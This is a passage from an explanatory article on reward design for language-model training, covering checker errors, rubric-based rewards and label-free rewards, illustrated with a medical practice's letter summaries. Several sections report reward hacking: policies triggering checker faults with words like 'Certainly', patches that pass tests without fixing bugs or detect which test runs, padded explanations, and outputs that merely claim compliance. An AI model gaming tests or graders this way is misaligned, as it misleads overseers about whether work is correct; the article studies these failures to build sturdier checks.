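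The practice mostly needs reliability. A base model that finds the right appointment somewhere in 256 responses doesn't help a receptionist without an answer key to identify it. The loss of pass@k matters more to someone writing code or formal proofs, who can run the checker on every attempt and keep the one that passes. If the model never gets a certain kind of letter right, RLVR would have nothing to reward, so the practice should first fine-tune it on correct answers from its staff or a stronger model.

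## What happens when the checker makes mistakes?

Researchers disagree about whether verifiable rewards are safe from the over-optimisation that affects learned rewards. Srivastava and Aggarwal argue in their survey that they are, because nobody can trick a compiler or a proof checker. Gupta and Joshi dispute this in their review of 58 studies of checker errors.

A checker can apply its test exactly and still give the wrong verdict. Suppose the practice's checker accepts any answer that contains "14th". It makes a false rejection when it turns down "14 March", which is right, and a false acceptance when it passes "The letter mentions the 3rd, the 14th and the 20th", which doesn't answer the question.

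### Which mistakes checkers make

Programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting right answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used mathematics checkers. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but on average they rejected 14% of right answers, for example because the program didn't treat 3 hours as equal to 180 minutes. They rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same correct rewordings.

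Tests for code often err in the other direction, by accepting wrong solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that pass a task's tests without fixing the bug. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. One patch detected which test was running and changed its behaviour accordingly.

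Those rates count any difference in behaviour from the official fix. On inputs that the bug report itself described, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 21.8%. Both models were also trying to cheat. For a more ordinary case, Rajan examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests, taken from the training data of an open coding agent. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong, and other model reviews gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%. Tests can also reject correct code. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks, in which at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

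Language models used as checkers tend to accept responses they should reject. According to Gupta and Joshi, some approve a response consisting of a single colon.

### Random mistakes weaken the signal

The simplest case is a checker whose mistakes have nothing to do with what the answer says. It accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b. If the policy is right with probability p, its expected reward is

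p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

With a = 10% and b = 20%, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.7p. A policy that is always wrong gets 0.1, and one that is always right gets 0.8. This difference is 70% of what it would be with an exact checker, but right answers still get a higher average reward than wrong ones. If a + b equals 1, the average reward no longer depends on p, and if a + b exceeds 1, wrong answers get the higher average reward.

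In GRPO, subtracting the group's average removes the constant a, but the checker's mistakes also change the group's standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong answers becomes (1 − a − b)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards the checker gives. The table applies this formula to the same error rates, assuming large groups.

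| Chance of a right answer | Gap with an exact checker | Gap with a = 10%, b = 20% | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |
| 25% | 2.31 | 1.57 | 68% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |

Random mistakes do the most damage on prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. They also make training noisier when groups are small. Eight wrong answers to a prompt would normally produce no update, but with a = 10% there is a 57% chance that the checker accepts at least one of them. If it accepts only one, that answer gets as large an advantage as a lone right answer would. These false rewards mostly cancel out over time because they land on different wrong answers each time.

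In Rad and colleagues' idealised analysis, random mistakes slow learning but don't change where it ends, provided a + b is below 1. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, learning turned into unlearning at a + b = 1, as predicted. But real training runs stop at some point, so slower learning leaves the model less accurate. When the signal was at 30% of full strength, the policy scored 16.0 if most mistakes were false rejections and 14.6 if most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when trained with an exact checker.

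Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for every response to a prompt. When they did this for 20% of the response groups, the final score was within 1 point of the 89.0% from training without reversals, though the margin of error allows for a loss of up to 2.9 points. With 30% of groups reversed, the score was about 2 points lower than without reversals.

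Reversing a whole group is a fairly mild kind of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage, so with 20% of groups reversed, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its strength. When the team reversed 10% of individual responses, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they reversed 10% of whole groups.

### Mistakes the policy can repeat

Like an AI judge, a real checker tends to repeat its mistakes, and the policy can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, adding one fault at a time to an otherwise exact checker. The table gives the models' accuracy on new sums.

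| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
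| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The policies avoided the formatting fault by leaving out the mark. In a more extreme test, where the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to do its math in Chinese.

False acceptances were much more harmful. When the word "Certainly" triggered them, the Qwen policy learned to open its responses with the word and then mostly did the sum correctly. But soon almost every response earned the reward, so the reward no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When the trigger was "python", the policy began to write Python-like code and make up the output instead of doing the arithmetic it could already do.

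The checker's error rate before training didn't predict the result. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage than accepting them on both sides, even though it covers half as many wrong answers. One instruction-tuned model trained normally despite the "python" fault because it never wrote the word. The result depends on how often the policy already produces the trigger, and on whether the trigger tends to come with good or bad answers.

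*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) found a similar fault that nobody had planted. Models had to infer a logical rule from labelled examples, but the checker tested only whether their output gave those examples the right labels. Some models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, listed each example's label instead of stating a rule. A stricter checker also required the output to work on a disguised version of the same problem, where a list of labels fails. Training with that checker eliminated the shortcut.

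### Seven faulty checkers and an exact one

Many tasks outside mathematics have only a rough checker, so nobody can tell how far its reward is from the truth. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could measure the gap. A 4-billion-parameter policy explained why an access rule had allowed or blocked a request. Each request had ten features, such as the user's role. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features had decided each case. An explanation's true score rose when it cited those features and fell when it cited others.

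The team trained the policy for 150 steps against each of seven kinds of faulty checker. The exact checker also scored every response, but its scores didn't affect training. Before this training, the policy's true score on new access rules was 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used for training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
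| Tests whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Tests only whether the policy states the right decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated set of access rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Asks a language model which features the explanation cites | 0.865 |

The checker that tested whether a response cited enough features couldn't detect padding. In its first run, it gave the trained policy 0.940 on new rules, while the true score was 0.667. A typical late response cited eight features when three had decided the case. The decision-only checker gave no training signal on 137 of the 150 steps because nearly every response stated the right decision.

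With ten features, misreading each one 15% of the time affects about 80% of responses, even though that rate is lower than Plesner and colleagues' 20%. The outdated rules and the language model judge did no clear harm because they still ranked explanations in nearly the right order.

Arunkumar and colleagues could mostly predict these results by auditing the checker alone. They wrote explanations of known quality, including padded ones, and measured how often the checker preferred the worse of two and whether it scored too high or too low on average. For the same amount of misranking, checkers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage. The audit measures misranking and the direction of scoring errors, which a plain error rate leaves out, so its success is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' finding that error rates don't predict the outcome. The audit works only for the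 kinds of bad answer that someone thought to include.

The padding fault lowered the true score in all ten further runs, clearly in seven. These runs used different software, and some used a second model. The score fell by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally, and the team couldn't explain the difference.

### Why the training record can't reveal the problem

Without an exact checker, that team would have seen only a rising reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when a rising reward hides falling correctness. Suppose the checker never rejects a right answer. If it accepts a share A of all responses, and a share w of the accepted ones are wrong, then the share of correct responses is A(1 − w). If A rises from 50% to 60% while w rises from 20% to 40%, the reward goes up but correctness falls from 40% to 36%. For small changes, correctness falls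 whenever

A × (rise in w) > (1 − w) × (rise in A)

Wrong answers that the checker accepts can become more common in two ways. First, their influence on each update is proportional to their share, so training reinforces them more as they become more common. Second, rewarding right answers can also make these wrong answers more likely. If both kinds of answer mention "the 14th" and rejected answers don't, training favours mentioning it, and listing every date may be the easiest way for the policy to do so.

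Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect accepted errors from the training record alone. Suppose two practices have the same letters, model and checker. All the accepted answers are right at the first, but the doctors at the second would call some of them wrong if anyone asked. Both practices end up with the same prompts, responses and rewards, so no analysis of those records can tell them apart. For the same reason, a KL penalty can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without also losing right ones. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Audit-First VAPO* that limiting the size of an update shrinks a harmful update but doesn't correct its direction.

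The proof assumes there is no outside knowledge of what counts as correct. A doctor who read the responses would soon notice the lists of dates, but that would amount to an audit, because the doctor's judgement is new information.

Moya and colleagues use audits to change the training. Someone labels a sample of accepted answers as right or wrong, and an extra term in the training update makes the wrong ones less likely. The method removes any part of that term that would slow the rise in acceptance, so probability taken from accepted wrong answers goes to right ones.

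They tested this on a small model that replaced digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were right. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were right. When the team audited every accepted answer, 97.2% were right, and when they audited a random quarter of them, 95.2% were.

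The experiment made the problem unusually easy, because every prompt contained the same loophole, the model had already practised using it, and the audits were never wrong. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers is also a lot of work. If the practice samples eight answers to each of 5,000 letters and the checker accepts half, the practice has to read 5,000 answers per pass, as many as the comparisons it hoped to avoid.

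### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Plesner and colleagues. Training on wrong answer keys made their models 8–10% worse at mathematics than training on correct ones, and real annotation mistakes in a database-query task lowered accuracy by 5–12%. They also explain that models in earlier studies could learn from supposedly all-wrong keys because some of those keys were right.

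Gupta and Joshi explain these seemingly conflicting results by the type of error in each study. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a prompt came up, so the errors averaged out. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang also took their wrong keys from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded errors the model was already inclined to make.

But a repeated mistake isn't always destructive. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained models on 250 Python problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or a larger set (about 105 per problem). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Of the programs Zhang examined that seemed to be falsely accepted, about half were actually wrong. Yet the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. Wrong programs earned rewards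 on individual problems, but the models found no trick that worked on every problem. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so the result may not hold for stronger models or longer training.

Model-based checkers are riskier because one phrase can fool them on every prompt. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. Better accuracy on a fixed test doesn't prevent this. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate, but the policy learned to fool it and averaged 55.6% on mathematics tests. The policy averaged 57.3% when the same model did the rechecking without fine-tuning, and 55.0% with rules alone.

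Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. A more capable policy makes fewer ordinary mistakes, but it may find more loopholes in the checker, as the newer attacker did in Rajan's audit.

### The data a checker needs

Before training, the practice can sample answers from its untrained policy and have staff review both the accepted and the rejected ones. Zhang scored 16 samples per problem with both sets of tests, and the results predicted where false acceptances would occur during training, with a correlation of 0.80. The practice should also try the checker on deliberately awkward answers, such as an empty response, a list of every date, or "not the 14th". *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes this kind of testing for checkers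 in general.

If the review turns up many false rejections, a small model can recheck only the answers that the program rejects. *TinyV* (2025) does this, and Gupta and Joshi report that it adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each training step take 6% longer. But the small model can wrongly accept answers, so its decisions need auditing too.

Fixing a false acceptance requires a new test. Like DeepSeek's tests for programming problems, it should accept a known right answer and reject a known wrong one. Rajan found that 61.9% of repair tests written by a language model failed on the official fix. After Rajan discarded those, a model judge labeled some of the remaining tests as blocking the wrong fix. In 42 cases, that label could be checked by running the test, and it was wrong in 16 of them. By running each test on both the official fix and the wrong one, Rajan obtained working tests for 290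 of 324 wrong fixes.

Reviews also have to continue during training, because the policy changes. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with near misses, the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. If staff read 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no mistakes, the true rate of false acceptance is probably below 1%. But that is weak evidence about the policy a few hundred steps later, so several small reviews spread over training are more useful than one large one.

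The practice should also keep one stricter check out of the reward. It could set aside a few hundred letters, have staff record the right appointment for each, and require the policy to give exactly one date. If the training reward keeps rising while the score on these letters falls, the policy is probably exploiting the checker and training should stop. Adding the stricter check to the reward would improve it, but the practice would then need a new held-out check.

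## Can written criteria stand in for preferences where no program can check the answer?

A program can check whether a model has identified the appointment a patient wants to move, but it can't check whether a two-sentence summary gives the doctor the important information. A rubric splits that judgement into smaller questions for a judge model to answer, so nobody has to compare two summaries.

### From a list of criteria to a number

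Every prompt comes with a list of criteria, each with a weight. The judge reads the prompt, the response and a criterion, and marks the criterion as met (1) or not met (0). The reward is

reward = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so a response loses points by meeting it. For the dizziness letter, a doctor might write:

- +5: says that the dizziness began after she started the new tablets
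- +3: says that she wants to move her appointment
- −4: states something that isn't in the letter

A summary that reports the dizziness, leaves out the appointment and invents a fever meets the first and third criteria, so its reward is (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. Without the fever it would get 5/8, or 0.625. The division puts short and long rubrics on the same scale, where the highest reward is 1.

A rubric with a single criterion, marked by a checker instead of a judge, gives the right-or-wrong reward of RLVR. More criteria allow finer distinctions. The three above allow eight combinations of marks, each with a different reward, so GRPO is less likely to get a group of summaries with identical scores. Rubrics can help even where an answer key exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty reasoning steps that a check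 of the final answer would miss.

A developer can also give the judge the whole rubric and ask for one rating from 1 to 10. This avoids choosing exact weights, but a low rating no longer shows which criterion the response failed.

### From safety rules to checklists

*Constitutional AI* had already given a judge written principles, but they were general, and the judge had to decide what counted as harmful. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted tighter control over how OpenAI's models refuse requests. Human labels had caused problems. For example, when users mentioned self-harm, some annotators preferred answers with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help someone in another country.

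The team split its safety policy into true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true, and a weighted sum of these probabilities gave a safety score. During training, the team added this score to the one from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

Fitting the weights required no human comparisons. The rules determined which answers were better, so the team could have a model write one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one answer containing the forbidden material, and know their order in advance. Researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's prompts. The grader had to be large, since accuracy on those labels rose from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

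On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels. A model trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, so the human safety labels lowered the score, mostly by causing needless refusals.

Mu and colleagues applied the same rules to every request of a given type, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each prompt its own rubric. Language models wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using a reference answer for each. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. One question asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood was dangerously acidic. Its rubric listed the right formula and a safe dose for the first four hours as essential, and an explanation of one blood value as optional.

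The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested the medical version on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a policy trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

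HealthBench began as a test, but researchers now also train on it because physician-written criteria are rare. *Rubricon* (2026), a study of automatic rubric writing, trains on it partly because of its size. Gunjal and colleagues held back 1,000 of its conversations, trained on about 3,500 others, and compared sources of training signal.

| Training signal | Score on held-out conversations |
|---|---|
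| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by a model that had a reference answer were about as useful as those written by physicians. But much of the benefit came from the reference answer, since rubrics written without it barely beat plain ratings that used it. GPT-4o-mini assigned both the rewards and the final grades, so part of every gain may reflect its grading biases.

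*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) tested written criteria using 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. For each instruction, small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways a response could fail. The same large model then scored two new responses on every item of this checklist. Where possible, a short program also checked the item. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on the 40% of pairs that differed most on some item, and did the same with pairs chosen by two downloaded reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM.

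| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| The large model, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| The large model, with checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The table only partly supports the paper's title. Checklists did best on InFoBench and FollowBench, which, like checklists, test whether a response meets a list of requirements. Skywork did better on the two tests of general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Both reward models were also general-purpose, so the study doesn't show that a checklist would beat one trained on the practice's own comparisons.

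The checklist clearly helped the judge, though. Without one, the large model's preferences lowered all four scores. In one case, it gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and garbled text in several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95 and 0. The method's main drawback is the computing time it needs, since grading the responses took about four days on eight high-end processors.

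### Who writes the criteria?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best-known measurement of how well models write criteria unaided. It contains 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, including many where the worse one was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, two experts independently wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists, keeping only what both supported. Judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better response about 58% of the time. Using the experts' rubrics instead raised accuracy by about 27 points.

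When writing criteria, models mostly restated the explicit instructions and missed what the request implied. For example, a walking tour for elderly visitors needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if nobody asks for them. At the medical practice, a model might write a criterion that the summary be "clear and complete" but omit one for whether it states if the dizziness began before or after the new tablets.

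This seems to conflict with the HealthBench result, where model-written rubrics matched the physicians', but the conditions differed. The model wrote its HealthBench rubrics from reference answers that already contained much of what an expert would look for, and the RubricBench pairs were selected to be hard.

Preference pairs offer another way to find the missing criteria. *OpenRubrics* (2025) has a model compare a preferred response with a rejected one and propose criteria that separate them. It keeps only the rubrics that lead a model to pick the response labelled as preferred, then uses them to train a rubric writer and a judge.

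*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a shared bank of criteria from about 36,600 human-labelled pairs in the HelpSteer3 dataset. A small network picks up to six criteria for each prompt. Training sets the criteria's weights with the same loss as a Bradley–Terry reward model, but the difference in score comes from a judge's comparison of the two responses on each criterion. After each round, the method finds pairs that it still gets wrong or only just gets right, writes more hard examples like them, and adds criteria that distinguish the better response from the worse one.

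| Rubric used by the judge, GPT-OSS-120B | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Its own | 59.0% |
| Selected from the bank | 82.8% |
| Experts' | 83.1% |

The bank nearly closed the gap overall, but on safety questions it reached 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the experts' rubrics. Rare, serious distinctions may not appear often enough in ordinary preference data. The practice would still have to collect comparisons, but the method would turn them into criteria that a doctor could read and correct.

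*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan et al., 2026) trains a generative reward model to write criteria suited to each request and use them to score one response at a time. The model learns from preference pairs alone, so nobody has to supply absolute ratings. Training raised accuracy on two reward-model benchmarks by an average of 8.7% in relative terms, and policies trained with the reward model improved by 13.6% on two instruction-following tests. Both figures are comparisons with the starting models, so they don't show how much the criteria add beyond an ordinary reward model trained on the same pairs.

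### Criteria that nobody wrote down

Criteria drawn from pairs of responses miss what the two responses have in common. If both summaries mention the patient's fall, comparing them will never produce the criterion "mentions the fall", and a policy could later omit the fall without losing points. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore have a model write criteria from the task alone, after reasoning about what the user needs and how a response could fail. They use preference labels only for filtering, keeping the 30,310 of 41,388 pairs where the rubric led the judge to score the preferred response higher.

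The same experiments also show that a rubric can become better at predicting preferences but describe the task less well. Further training of the rubric writer raised its accuracy on preference pairs but made its rubrics less like the experts'. Among the rival reward models that compared responses in pairs, the most accurate produced a policy that simply claimed to have followed the instructions and scored lower than it had before training on a test of checkable instructions.

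*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) calls exploiting a rubric's wording in this way "linguistic reward hacking". A model could do the same by ending a summary with "This covers all of the patient's symptoms". The checklist team saw an early version of the problem when some of its models wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The team added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly and without irrelevant material. The practice could add a similar requirement to its rubric.

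### Cheap graders in medicine, law and finance

A rubric also needs a judge to apply it thousands of times. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested how good that judge has to be. Three of them had earlier studied randomly reversed test results on Python problems, but this study used real mistakes that language models made when grading against expert rubrics.

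The researchers used 3,600 medical prompts from HealthBench, and 225 legal and 269 financial prompts from PRBench, a benchmark of professional tasks. They tested 52 models as graders and chose 12 for training runs. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for medicine, and only the 8-billion-parameter model for law and finance, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then graded the trained models' responses to new prompts.

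The table gives results on the hard medical prompts, out of 100. Agreement is the share of criteria on which a grader gave the same mark as a frontier model, averaged over the three frontier models. A dash means no run was completed.

| Grader used in training | Agreement | 8B policy | 4B policy | 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | – | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 34 | 31 | 26 |
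| GPT-OSS-20B | 81% | 28 | 26 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 34 | 31 | 27 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 21 | 12 | 3 |

Gemma 4 26B, a small open model, did as well as any grader here. Across all three fields, policies trained with it averaged 1.0 point below those trained with the best grader in each test. The gap was about 2.7 points for GPT-OSS-20B, which was even cheaper. That average includes a larger loss of 6.2 points on the mixed set of hard and easier medical prompts, where training with GPT-OSS-20B achieved less than half of the available improvement.

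Grading 1,000 medical responses cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. A 100-step training run requires grading 96,000 responses, so grading would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Most of the difference comes from the price per token, though Opus also judged one criterion per call while Gemma judged up to three.

But some weak graders did harm. With LFM2 24B, whose marks were close to random, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy collapsed, and its average response shrank from 808 tokens to about one. Qwen3 8B did even more damage to the larger policies, although it agreed with the frontier models almost as often as Gemma 4 26B did. Plesner and colleagues couldn't explain why. Measuring agreement can therefore help rule out a hopeless grader, but it isn't enough to establish that a grader is safe to use.

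The legal and financial results are harder to interpret. With Gemma 4 26B, the score rose from 30 to 41 in law and from 23 to 45 in finance, even though the datasets were so small that training reused each prompt more than 20 times. During the same runs, responses grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to almost the 5,000-token limit, and between 35% and 96% of them were cut off. The added length may be partly useful detail and partly padding that happens to satisfy more criteria.

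The team had no budget to repeat runs under controlled conditions, so small gaps may be due to chance. It also had no budget to train with the frontier graders, and it chose the two graders it recommends after seeing the results. The practice could safely copy the general approach of trying two or three cheap graders in short runs and having doctors read the policies' outputs.

### When judges disagree

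The three frontier models in that study gave the same mark on only 81.5% of criteria, so splitting a judgement into yes/no questions doesn't remove disagreement. Disagreement between judges can also affect the trained policy. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards* with five different judges, keeping everything else the same. The HealthBench scores ranged from 29.6 to 33.9, compared with 25.7 for the untrained model, so training with the worst judge produced about half the improvement of training with the best.

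Judges also differed in how much they encouraged long answers. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, 97% of responses from the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached the 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before training. For GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters without lowering the score.

Averaging two judges' ratings didn't help, because the result fell between the scores from using each judge alone. Liu and colleagues made two improvements, one of which was to give more weight to the more confident judge. Each judge's weight is 1/(1 + variance), where the variance is calculated from the probabilities it assigned to each rating from 1 to 5. If one judge is certain of a 4 and another is split evenly between 2 and 4, their average ratings are 4 and 3, their weights are 1 and 0.5, and the combined rating is 3.67.

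They also dropped responses on which the judges strongly disagreed from training, by setting each one's reward to the average of the rest of its group so that its advantage was zero. Together the two changes raised the score to 36.4. GPT-4o-mini graded these results and was also one of the training judges, which could have inflated the score. The practice could instead send summaries that split its judges to a doctor, and rewrite whichever criterion caused the disagreement.

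### Weights that distort the ranking

A rubric's weights also determine which faults a response can make up for. In the example at the start, a summary with both required facts and an invented fever scores (5 + 3 − 4)/8 = 0.5. A summary that mentions only the appointment and invents nothing scores 3/8 = 0.375. Few doctors would prefer the summary with the invented fever, but nobody would notice that it scores higher until a case like this came up.

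Liu and Wang avoid this by separating hard rules from matters of degree. Their reward is the number of hard rules met, plus a fraction below 1 for everything else. A response that meets three rules with poor style therefore still beats one that meets two with perfect style. However, meeting one hard rule can still make up for breaking another, so an invented fever would need a stronger penalty, such as setting the whole reward to zero.

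Criteria with equal weights can also affect a response's total score unequally. Many judges give each criterion a continuous score, based on how much more probable "yes" is than "no". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's gain as its average score when a response meets it, minus its average when the response doesn't. Suppose three criteria have equal weights, and the gain is 20 for naming the right date, 6 for stating the request and 4 for conveying urgency. A summary that only names the date would then typically beat one that only does the other two.

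Rescaling every criterion to the same gain, the obvious fix, made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. Plain yes/no marks did far worse, at 31.4%, because they produce many ties. The team's own method estimates a typical low and a typical high score from each group of responses and limits scores to that range. This reduces how far one very confident mark can outweigh the others, and it ranked responses better than the other methods they tried.

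For an ordinary rubric, carefully tuning the criteria's weights may not be worth much effort. Gunjal and colleagues found that the choice of criteria mattered more than their exact weights. Removing the importance labels from their rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

### The expert work that remains

Writing a separate rubric for every prompt takes a lot of expert time. HealthBench contains about 48,000 criteria from clinicians, nearly ten per conversation. A doctor could probably choose between two summaries faster than they could write ten criteria for one letter.

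A single rubric for the whole task takes much less work to produce. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the investment company Vanguard for rewriting search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. Before training, the team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria and checked that a judge using them ranked good and bad rewrites as the experts had. The rubric score, combined with a measure of whether the search found the answer, gave different rewards within 44% of groups of rewrites, compared with 6.5% for a right-or-wrong reward. Search results improved by up to about 6%. The training questions came with known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the rubric would work alone.

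This approach suits the practice because its letters all need the same kind of summary, whereas the generic criteria that failed in *Rubrics as Rewards* had to cover thousands of unrelated medical questions. Doctors could grade 100 summaries, explain each grade, and agree on a handful of criteria. For criteria that depend on the letter, such as which symptoms are new, they could write reference summaries for a sample of letters and let a model extract the facts.

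They would then need to check the judge's marks one criterion at a time. They should also compare a few dozen pairs of summaries from the trained policy without looking at the rubric. If they often prefer the summary with the lower score, the rubric is probably missing a criterion, and asking them why they prefer it is the quickest way to find out which one.

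## Can a reward be learned without any labels?

Even a short rubric takes doctors' time, so the practice could first look at what it already has: thousands of letters, perhaps some summaries that doctors wrote, a record of what doctors did after reading the model's summaries, and the language model itself. Researchers have tried to get a reward from each of these.

### Which text comes next?

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained reward models on unlabelled web pages about mathematics. They cut the text into passages of 1,536 tokens and used the first 512 tokens of each as the prompt and the rest as the response. In a batch of 32 passages, each prompt has one true response and 31 that belong to other passages. The Bradley–Terry loss treats the true response as preferred to each of the others, which gives 992 comparisons per batch. The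 training text came to 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 passages, enough for more than 200,000 comparisons.

This method raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points overall and 16.1 points on the mathematics questions. But the model started near chance and finished at 36.2%, while a Skywork reward model of the same size, trained on 26 million curated preference pairs, scores 74.7%. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reached 57.0%.

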